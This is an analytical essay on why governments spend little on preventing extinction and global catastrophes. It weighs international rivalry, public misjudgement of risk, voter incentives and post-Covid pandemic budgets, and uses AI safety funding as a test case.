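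If that is right, neglecting future people reduces spending on preventing such a war and on preventing extinction by the same proportion. This neglect does not explain why governments pay far more to save a living person from a road accident than from a catastrophe.

### Rivalry

The simple model leaves out the sacrifices, other than money, that safety can require. In that model, a selfish country spends too little on safety but has no reason to create danger. Real countries build nuclear arsenals and hurry to develop powerful AI, largely because they fear what their rivals will do.

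Suppose two countries are racing to build advanced AI. If one slows down to do more testing, the risk of extinction falls by 1 percentage point, but its rival's chance of winning rises by 20 points. Let *L* be how bad it would be for the country to lose the race, as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. Slowing down is worthwhile only if

0.01 > 0.20 × *L*, or *L* < 0.05

A government that thinks losing is a tenth as bad as extinction will keep racing, because slowing down alone would do it twice as much harm as good. Its rival reasons the same way. If both slowed down, neither would lose ground and the risk would fall by 2 points, so both would be better off. But each would then be tempted to speed up again, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

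Giving more weight to future people might not help. If losing the race would spoil a fixed fraction of the future, a longer or better future raises both sides of the comparison by the same proportion, so the answer stays the same. A government that expects its rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny will set *L* higher and race harder. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a pre-emptive war because they feared lasting totalitarian rule.

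Concern for foreigners has a better effect. Extinction would kill the rival's citizens too, but they would not suffer from their own country's victory. In the example, if a country that receives a quarter of the world's benefit from slowing down counted everyone's benefit equally, the gain would rise from 1 point to 4. The loss would stay at 2 as long as only its own people suffered from the rival's victory. The country would then slow down even if its rival did not.

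The argument's weak point is the value of *L*. The winner of a race that ends in extinction dies with everyone else, so leaders who understood the danger should accept a considerable risk of losing in order to avoid extinction. But leaders may regard conquest as almost as bad as extinction, or doubt that the danger is real. They may also think their own AI would be safer than their rival's, which makes slowing down itself look dangerous.

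Companies face similar pressure. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner argue that a company that wants to keep people in charge of important decisions may have to hand those decisions over to AI, because less cautious competitors are cutting their costs by doing so. They expect the pressure to be strongest in the armed forces, where slow human decisions could lose a battle.

A company also has much less to lose than the public. Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price. The lives of all Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion at $7 million per life, roughly 1,500 times as much. Shareholders who thought only about their investment would treat a catastrophe that killed everyone as no worse than a bankruptcy. Leigh concludes that markets reward a company that builds a more capable system much more reliably than one that delays a dangerous release. Safety is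 profitable when customers want it, since a business will not buy an AI system that leaks its data or deletes its files. That gives companies a reason to prevent everyday failures, but much less reason to guard against a disaster that has never happened.

Rivalry explains the lack of restraint better than it explains small safety budgets. A vaccine stockpile or an asteroid telescope gives no advantage to an enemy. Safety research can take researchers and computing power away from building more capable AI, but at present it uses very little of either. The United States could increase CAISI's $11 million budget tenfold without noticeably slowing its AI companies. The larger budget would still be less than a thousandth of what Americans would be willing to pay to remove a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction.

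## Ignorance and misjudgement as the cause

Most people know that humanity could die out. The typical American estimates the chance at close to what experts do, and wants far more spent on prevention. But people overestimate how much the world spends now. Poor judgement explains more of the underinvestment than ignorance does, because people will pay only slightly more to avoid a much larger disaster. Yet Americans have worried about AI since 2023, and their government still spends very little on making it safe.

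People who blame low spending on ignorance may mean that voters and politicians have never heard of the risks, that they have heard of them but underrate the chance of a disaster or fail to grasp its size, or that experts know too little to advise anyone. Publicity would solve the first problem, but it would do little to correct misjudgement and could not supply knowledge that experts lack.

### What the public knows

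Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report five studies of people they recruited online. In July 2022 they asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to die out within 100 years, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The median among 143 Chinese participants in February 2023 was 15 per cent. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, the median forecast was 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. About 92 per cent of the Americans thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

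These percentages depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1 per cent of people gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. Estimates also fall about a millionfold when researchers ask for odds instead of percentages. People who answer 5 per cent may therefore mean little more than "unlikely but possible", though even that shows they are aware of the risk.

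The same Americans knew much less about budgets. Their median guess was that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk, and they thought it should spend 11 per cent. The true share is about 0.003 per cent counted narrowly and 0.03 per cent counted broadly, so the guess was roughly 70 to 700 times too high. The 11 per cent, or $13 trillion a year, is unlikely to be a considered budget, since few people have a feel for shares of world income. But a voter who believes the world already spends twice Ord's longer-term target has little reason to demand more. None of the five studies tested whether people would want a change after learning the real figure.

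### Disasters without precedent

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) applies this to human extinction, which nobody can recall an example of because it has never happened. In one study he describes, people's errors in estimating how often various causes of death occur closely matched how often two newspapers reported those causes. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. When a dam stops the small floods, they take fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then do enough damage to raise the yearly average.

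Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the result a "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. They often get a warning as fish become scarcer and more expensive, and many societies have learned to limit their catch. Wiener pointed out in a 2005 book review that some catastrophes would come without such a warning and leave little or no time to respond.

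Wiener develops the idea in a later article, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of his lecture on the subject, which has the same title, lists three sources of neglect: people cannot recall an example, very large death tolls numb them, and the law deters too little. Deterrence is weak because the courts that would punish whoever caused a global catastrophe might not survive it. Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that nobody can learn from such an event afterwards, rather than that its probability is uncertain.

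He also suggests that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public worries more about familiar dangers. The survey answers on extinction do not fit this well, since the American median was about the same as the experts' and the Chinese median was higher. Wiener's review also cites contrary evidence that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks while neglecting routine ones.

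Availability can explain both errors, because a rare danger may still be easy to picture. Films have made hostile machines easy to picture, and Yudkowsky complains that reporters mention *Terminator* as if it were a historical case. If availability drives concern, people should worry more about AI than about a volcanic eruption that ruins several harvests, so availability is a poor explanation for how little is spent on reducing AI risk.

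Insurance is a closer comparison, because people tend to buy too little cover against unlikely but ruinous losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI companies, distinguishes myopic people, who underestimate the average risk, from optimistic people, who know the average but think their own risk is lower. This optimism makes no sense for an individual facing extinction, because everyone would die together. It could still affect an AI company that accepts the average danger but believes its own systems are safer than its rivals'.

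### Insensitivity to scale

People's concern also grows much more slowly than the number of victims. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups' average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how that image makes them feel.

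The same happens with human lives. In another study that Yudkowsky cites, researchers described a risk from drinking water as either 0.004 or 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The larger risk was about 600 times as great, but people would pay only four times as much to avoid it, $15.23 instead of $3.78. If each payment removed the whole risk for a year, the price per expected death avoided was

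$3.78 / 0.000004 = $945,000 for the small risk

$15.23 / 0.00243 = about $6,300 for the large one

The price of a life therefore fell by a factor of 150. Free riding between countries can explain spending about a quarter of the right amount, but an error this large could explain spending only a sixtieth.

A survey about tap water may not be a good guide to national budgets. American agencies multiply lives by a fixed value, which prevents insensitivity to scale where they do the calculation. The sums the United States gave up during Covid-19 and has spent on asteroids imply a value of about $0.75–1.2 million per life, roughly a tenth of the official one. If insensitivity to scale explains this gap, its effect on real decisions is closer to tenfold than to 150-fold.

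Yudkowsky adds a bias that looks like free riding but has a different cause. In one experiment, smoke seeped into a room where people were waiting. People waiting alone reported it 75 per cent of the time. In groups of three, someone would have reported it 98 per cent of the time if each person had acted independently, but someone did so only 38 per cent of the time. Selfishness cannot explain this, because everyone was in danger. Each person looked to see whether the others were alarmed, and the others were doing the same. Governments may similarly take one another's small budgets as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

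Either side of the debate can easily use these findings to dismiss the other. For example, a sceptic can attribute the fear of AI to films, and a campaigner can attribute complacency to the lack of precedent. Yudkowsky warns that every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit some psychological error, so anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should show that the opponent has the facts wrong.

### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

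Parfit thought most people would misjudge how much worse it is to kill everyone than to kill nearly everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent or the step from 80 to 100 per cent was the bigger loss. Anyone who chose the second step counted as finding extinction uniquely bad, because the first step involves four times as many deaths.

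Schubert and colleagues randomly gave different people different versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain (1,251 people) | United States (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die, not humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile but do not die | 47% | 29% | – | – |
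| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility versions draw attention away from human deaths. Both raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of the sterility version in the American sample could be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget about the future. People who scored as more reflective on a short reasoning test were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

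Forgetfulness is only part of the explanation, however. After a reminder about the long term, half of the British participants and 61 per cent of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some may doubt that the future will be good, and others may see no loss in people never being born. More information about the risks would not settle these disagreements about values or prospects. Participants may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted.

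This attitude does not justify small budgets either. Shulman and Thornley justify their package by the lives it could save among Americans alive today, so someone who thinks extinction is exactly as bad as 8 billion deaths should still support it.

### How high people rank prevention

People give extinction great importance when asked about it on its own. In the 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63 per cent of American respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when the researchers asked another 251 Americans in March 2024 to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Opinions also varied more on extinction than on any other issue.

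Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the American sample and 40 per cent in the Chinese one, far above participants' own estimates of the chance. A 30 per cent chance of everyone dying means 2.4 billion expected deaths, so a threshold this high is hard to defend on the basis of expected deaths.

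Two experiments tested whether people's minds could be changed. In January 2023, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This made the larger stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But this group gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the other half did.

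In a March 2023 study of 568 Americans, some took a 10–15 minute lesson in multiplying the chance of a disaster by its size. Most understood it, with 85 per cent getting at least two of three practice questions right. The lesson did not change their priorities or how likely they thought extinction had to be before preventing it should come first. It did lower their median estimate of the risk of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent, so by their own standards they had even less reason to put preventing it first.

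Priorities may therefore be fairly fixed, or depend on things the researchers did not measure in detail, such as a wish to relieve present suffering or doubt that spending would work. They also seem to depend on how researchers ask about them. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers mean favouring extinction prevention, the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second.

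People can rank preventing extinction low and still want much more spent on it. Governments spend far more on transport, which came seventh, than on preventing global catastrophes. The public's priorities do not explain why preventing extinction gets so little money, though they may explain why it is not at the top of the budget.

### What experts know

Few academics study these risks under the names "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched an open catalogue of academic work for those terms and found 3,437 documents, of which they kept 1,105 as relevant. The number published annually grew by about 23 per cent a year, from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Most of the work comes from the United States and Britain, and a small number of authors wrote much of it.

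The documents fall into ten groups, of which AI and climate change are among the largest. None of the groups is about nuclear war, although scientists have studied it for decades, probably because nuclear researchers seldom use the two search terms. Jehn and colleagues stress that they counted only work that uses the terms, so their total has the same weakness as a narrow count of spending. A small literature may also be as much a result of low funding as a cause of it.

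Extinction has no track record from which to estimate its likelihood, and more papers would not supply one. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh contrasts this with house fires. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, so a city can work out how many firefighters it needs and an insurer can set a fair price. Some of the gravest extinction dangers may also be ones that nobody has thought of.

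Uncertainty alone cannot explain low spending. If governments were just unsure of the risk, we would expect some to overestimate it and spend too much. Leigh thinks uncertainty is a reason to spend more, because nobody could learn from the mistake of spending too little. Uncertainty would explain a shortfall only if officials treated an unknown risk as zero. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, think they usually do, and point out that this habit works the same way however large the true risk is.

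### Why voters may not bother to learn

Leigh also argues that an individual voter gains almost nothing from studying existential risk, because one person has so little influence over it. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth about $3,850 to the average American if a life is valued at $7 million. If a voter has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding whether it goes ahead, a well-informed vote is worth less than a twentieth of a cent to that voter, far less than the value of the time an evening's reading would take.

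The result is very different if the voter cares about other people. The package is worth $1.27 trillion to all Americans, so the same chance of deciding the matter is worth about $127,000 to them collectively. A voter who gave each fellow citizen only 1 per cent of the weight they gave themselves would still value that chance at about $1,270, provided that learning about the risks would change their vote. So rational ignorance is a good explanation only for very selfish voters, or for elections in which the candidates do not differ on these risks.

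Voters also know little about almost every other public issue. Few study missile defence or the safety of bridges, yet governments spend heavily on both. Voters' ignorance can leave a budget too small only if officials, who are paid to know about the risks, have no other reason to act.

### The test of AI

AI is the best test of these explanations, because the public now believes it could be dangerous. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about its growing use was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. It was 52 per cent again in June 2026.

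Many of these people fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports on a September poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), probably describing the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

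Public spending has barely risen in response to the jump in concern in 2023. Congress has passed several years of budgets since then, yet CAISI, the US AI testing centre, gets only about 3 cents per American. The administration's requested increase for fiscal 2027 would raise this to 8 cents. Donors' spending on AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but the Pew figure hardly moved, so public concern does not seem to have driven that increase either.

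The polls may measure demand for rules more than for spending. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 per cent think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A government could do much of this without a large research budget, although somebody would still have to develop tests and check that companies met the standards.

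Concern is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. This could make agreement in Congress harder, but a Republican administration requested the large increase for CAISI.

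Pandemic funding also shows that knowing about a danger is not enough to secure large budgets, though it may be necessary. Everyone knew about pandemics after Covid-19, yet the Pandemic Fund's grants covered only about 4 per cent of the estimated gap in international funding.

### The paradox of doom

Accepting the danger might even make people less willing to invest in the future. Growiec and Prettner start from an old idea in economics, that people prefer to have things sooner partly because they may not live to enjoy them later. They then separate two reasons for not living. Each year a person dies with probability *m* from ordinary causes, and humanity dies out with probability *M*. For someone who cares only about themselves, a benefit next year is worth this fraction of the same benefit today:

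(1 − *M*) × (1 − *m*)

Children change the calculation. If a person cares about descendants as much as about themselves and the population stays constant, births make up for ordinary deaths, and the fraction becomes

1 − *M*

Having children lets a family continue after one member dies, but not if everyone dies. The risk of extinction therefore makes people discount the future, even if they care greatly about their descendants.

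Suppose a project costs $700 million now and would give people $1 billion of benefits in 50 years. If they think the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, the benefit is worth $1 billion × 0.999^50, or about $951 million, so the project is worthwhile. If they come to believe that the risk is 1 per cent, the benefit is worth only $605 million, and they should reject the project. Growiec and Prettner argue that valuing the future less in this way also weakens the motive to prevent extinction, which makes extinction even more likely.

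Jones reaches the opposite result because in his model spending reduces the risk itself. A higher starting risk leaves more risk to remove, and someone who survives the dangerous period goes on to a normal life. Growiec and Prettner keep *M* fixed when they calculate how people discount the future. They accept that their logic fails if people believe a particular measure would lower the risk.

The next table shows how much the project's value depends on what it does, assuming that every year of humanity's future is equally valuable and that nobody discounts for any other reason.

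| What the project does | Gain if the yearly risk is 0.1% | Gain if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of this year's risk, and later years are always at 0.1% | 0.1 years | 1 year |
| Removes a tenth of this year's risk, and later years are as risky as this one | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| Removes a tenth of the risk in every year | 111 years | 11 years |

The top row is like Jones's model, where the danger passes and a higher risk makes safety work more valuable. In the middle row, the larger cut in risk exactly offsets the shorter future, as in Thorstad's argument. The bottom row supports Growiec and Prettner even though the project lowers the risk, because a high remaining risk leaves less future to protect. Escaping the paradox therefore sometimes requires people to believe both that a measure works and that it, or something later, will make the world fairly safe.

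The paradox is weakest for selfish people. Someone with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes expects to live only about 40 more years even without extinction risk. Removing a tenth of this year's extinction risk adds about 1.4 days to that person's life expectancy if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year and about 10 days if it is 1 per cent, even if the risk never falls in later years. The objection mostly does not apply to Jones's calculation, because its baseline gives no weight to future generations.

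The paradox has two problems as an explanation of present budgets. First, Ord's risk of one in six per century is only about 0.18 per cent a year, far below the 5 per cent yearly discount rate common in economic models. It would reduce the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 9 per cent, which is far too little to account for spending a sixtieth of the right amount. Second, Growiec and Prettner say that politicians behave as if the risk of extinction were about zero. If so, fear of extinction cannot be making them impatient today, although it might limit their spending if they came to believe in the danger.

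## Electoral incentives as the cause, and how to tell the three causes apart

Elections give politicians only a weak reason to prevent disasters. American voters have rewarded presidents for relief payments but not for preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 of damage. Most voters say they want prevention, so they may fail to reward it because they rarely find out who paid for it. Covid-19 led to a burst of emergency funding that has largely ended, and a rise in regular health budgets that inflation has since cancelled out. This pattern fits both electoral incentives and misjudgement, and existing studies do not separate the two.

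### Why prevention wins few votes

Suppose a president spends $1 billion a year preparing for an outbreak that has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance of an outbreak within a four-year term is about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of cases, the president has raised taxes or cut other spending with no visible benefit. Voters who live through four years without an outbreak cannot tell whether the money worked or was unnecessary. For an existential catastrophe, using Ord's estimate of one in six per century, the chance within a single term is about 0.7 per cent.

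Politicians can take credit for relief much more easily than for prevention. Everyone can see the damage, the recipients know what they got, and the money arrives before the next election. In the lecture the Australian Treasury published, Leigh says that the costs of reducing these risks are immediate and concentrated, while the benefits are delayed and widely spread. A government could therefore understand a danger perfectly, and run a country large enough to justify acting alone, and still leave the work to its successors.

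### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of America's 3,141 counties. For each county, they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before each election and divided it into relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

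Some counties always lean towards one party, and some years go well for whoever is in power. Healy and Malhotra allowed for this by comparing each county with itself over time and removing the national swing in each election. In simplified form, their equation is

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + *a* × ln(1 + relief per person) + *b* × ln(1 + preparedness per person) + other factors

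The other factors include the damage from disasters and the party's previous result in the county. Healy and Malhotra estimated *a* at 0.454, clearly above zero, and *b* at −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would therefore gain the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Given the margin of error, any reward for preparedness spending is at most about a seventh as strong as the reward for relief.

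They also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so:

damage avoided = 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

extra spending = 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

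damage avoided per dollar = $49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37

Flood defences last longer than one cycle. Counting later benefits, with 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear each year, raises the figure to about $15. The statistical margin runs from roughly $3 to $27, and the damage covers only property and crops, not lives. Healy and Malhotra add that the next project would probably do less good than the average one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes a similar, later estimate of $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce.

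This shortfall arose inside one country, so free riding between countries cannot have caused it. If returns diminish as quickly as the free-riding model assumed, a government that stops spending when the next dollar would still avoid $15 of damage spends a fifteenth of the right amount. Free riding would divide that by another four, leaving a sixtieth, which matches the gap between the world's targeted spending and 0.18 per cent of GWP. The exact match is luck, since floods are much more familiar than engineered pandemics or dangerous AI. The $15 figure also reflects every cause of the shortfall, including any ignorance. But it makes a large domestic failure plausible even for hazards that everyone knows about.

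Healy and Malhotra found that voters gave no credit even for projects that began and finished within a single term, so the delay before the benefits arrive cannot fully explain the lack of credit. Larger projects won no more votes than smaller ones, and spending just before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. Individuals received only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money, so voters may partly have been rewarding personal payments rather than favouring relief over prevention. Either interpretation is discouraging for efforts to reduce existential risk, because a government cannot protect households one at a time from an asteroid or a pandemic.

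### What later studies found

Later work supports the finding on relief. Some states received more Covid-19 aid because they have more members of Congress per resident, and *Aid for Incumbents* (Clemens, Payson and Veuger, 2024) found that incumbents in statewide races from 2020 to 2022 did significantly better in those states. *The Politics of Disaster Relief*, a review of dozens of studies, concludes that citizens reward relief and punish slow responses, regardless of how well the government had prepared.

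Relief spending does not always help the president's party in elections, however. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that news coverage of the mishandled response in the first days outweighed the later payments.

The evidence that voters do not want prevention is weaker. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. Asked which should come first, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. When an open-ended question about disaster spending mentioned neither option, 30 per cent of people brought up prevention and 33 per cent relief.

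In the same survey, people rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Spending on prevention won 3.3 times as much extra support as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points if the governor had funded prevention and by 1.5 points if the governor had funded relief.

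Answers about imaginary governors have no real consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 proposals that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022 solely to prepare for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all proposals from state legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and supporters sometimes timed the vote to follow a disaster. But voters could see what each measure would cost, and some cost billions of dollars.

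Voters could want prevention and still fail to reward it because they don't know whether it happened. In the survey, the researchers told people what each governor had done. In a real election, few voters know whether the president paid for flood defences in their county, but those who received relief know it. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and a programme from the late 1990s offers some support. The federal government gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for local preparedness projects that involved residents and businesses. From 1996 to 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways.

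Politicians also seem to misread their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief, and were themselves more willing to spend on it. If legislators are misreading voters, part of the electoral problem is a mistake about public opinion, which better polling could correct.

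Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, found less encouraging evidence about public opinion. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median person gave preparedness $48 million. People who had lived through disasters gave no more than others did. People who read nothing extra gave preparedness an average of $44 million. Those who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more, a small increase given the size of the saving.

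Spending on prevention has grown since the period Healy and Malhotra studied. Rumbach, who writes on disaster policy, reports that from 2015 to 2024 FEMA, the federal disaster agency, spent about $2 billion a year on reducing future damage. His spending categories differ from Healy and Malhotra's, but the increase is too large for this difference to explain all of it. One reason for the growth may be that FEMA's main grant programme for this work releases its money after a disaster, when voters are paying attention.

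### What became of the money after Covid-19

If lack of attention is the problem, a disaster that everyone noticed should have increased spending. The Biden administration tried to use the disaster to secure more funding.

| Date | Request to Congress |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | $30 billion over four years |
| September 2021 | $65.3 billion plan, with at least $15 billion immediately |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years |
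| Budget for fiscal 2024 | $20 billion over five years |

By August 2021 Democrats in Congress were already considering major cuts to the first request, according to Common Dreams (2021). The second sought $65 billion for future pandemic preparedness (ASCP, 2021). The White House (2022) called the third, for $88.2 billion, historic. It included $4.5 billion to start what became the Pandemic Fund, according to the American Presidency Project, which is about five times what the fund awarded in its first two rounds. Congress never approved the $88.2 billion, and in the same month as the request it dropped $15.6 billion for Covid-19 itself from a spending bill, MM+M reported. Healio (2024) describes the last and smallest request.

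Emergency money did reach health departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) shows that nearly half of the $12.5 billion in grants the CDC made in fiscal 2023 was for Covid-19. Some emergency laws also paid for general improvements, such as better data systems. But this money was temporary. In March 2024 Congress took back $4.3 billion of it while slightly raising several regular preparedness budgets, according to Axios (2024). By May 2026 the second Trump administration had ended 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent. It also stopped research on drugs and vaccines for future pandemic viruses, citing the end of the Covid emergency as a reason, according to EHN's *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid*.

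The CDC's regular public health budget held up better. It rose by 9.0 per cent in fiscal 2022 and 11.2 per cent in fiscal 2023, and has stayed almost flat since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. That is about a fifth more than in 2021, but prices have risen by at least as much, so the agency can buy no more than it could then. The main American law on pandemic preparedness lapsed in 2023, and Congress had not renewed it by February 2026, according to the Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026).

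Congress has protected the older programmes from larger cuts. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the CDC's grants for state emergency preparedness by 52 per cent, according to ASPPH, an association of schools of public health. Congress cut the part of the budget that contains those grants by less than 3 per cent. Further cuts are under discussion for fiscal 2027, according to figures in the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* from ASPR, the health department's office for emergencies.

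| Programme ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA (developing drugs and vaccines) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield (buying them) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| National stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Grants to prepare hospitals | 240 | 240 | 0 |

About $105 million of the fall at BARDA is staff costs moved to another budget line. The hospital grants began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Healthbeat (2025) reports that the White House calls them wasteful, and that officials released most of the 2025 money nearly three months late. Even so, the programme has lasted more than twenty years. A vivid disaster can lead to lasting funding if Congress puts the money in the regular budget, but the amount may be far smaller than the sums politicians discuss soon after the disaster.

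Flood protection in New Orleans followed a similar course. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's defences and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina struck. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The survey questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain so large a drop.

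### How the three explanations differ

Free riding, ignorance and electoral incentives would each lead to low spending, so a small budget is not enough to tell which is the cause. The three explanations differ more in what they imply about how spending changes and how it compares across cases.

| | Free riding | Ignorance and misjudgement | Electoral incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small countries | Large countries pay, and small ones leave it to them | Size makes little difference | Size makes little difference, but leaders who face no election spend more |
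| Better information about the risk | Large countries spend more, but still less than is best for the world | Spending rises and stays higher | Little changes unless voters also learn who paid for prevention |
| A near miss | A lasting rise if it shows that the risk is higher than people thought | A rise that fades as people forget | A rise while voters are watching, and very little if nobody at home was hurt |

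Free-riding seems to fit the case of asteroids, because the United States, which has the largest economy, has paid for most of the search. The timing of this spending is harder to explain. NASA's spending on the search began to rise soon after 2010, before a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people. The increase continued for over a decade. Neither misjudgement nor electoral incentives predicts a rise that starts before a scare and outlasts it. None of the three explanations includes the scientists, contractors and campaigners who wanted a particular telescope and may have sustained the funding.

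Free riding is a poor explanation for underinvestment in pandemic preparedness. Hospital grants and the national stockpile mainly protect Americans, so the United States has no reason to leave them to other countries. Officials' ignorance is a poor explanation too. In July 2026 federal health agencies estimated that they needed $53.5 billion over three years to prepare for emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. Agencies have an interest in asking for more money, but they did warn the government.

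Earlier outbreaks are a test of whether near misses lead governments to prepare. Leigh describes SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warning shots, yet many rich countries entered the Covid-19 pandemic without enough protective equipment or tests. Most of those outbreaks did limited harm in rich countries, so voters had little reason to demand protection. But people who expect the next outbreak to resemble the last would also have failed to prepare, even if politicians never faced elections.

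Free riding explains government spending on AI risk poorly, because it predicts that the smaller country would spend less, yet Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI. Ignorance explains it little better, because public concern jumped in 2023 and US federal spending hardly changed. Electoral incentives can explain why spending hardly changed if voters don't know what CAISI is or who funds it, but they don't explain why Britain, which also holds elections, spends more.

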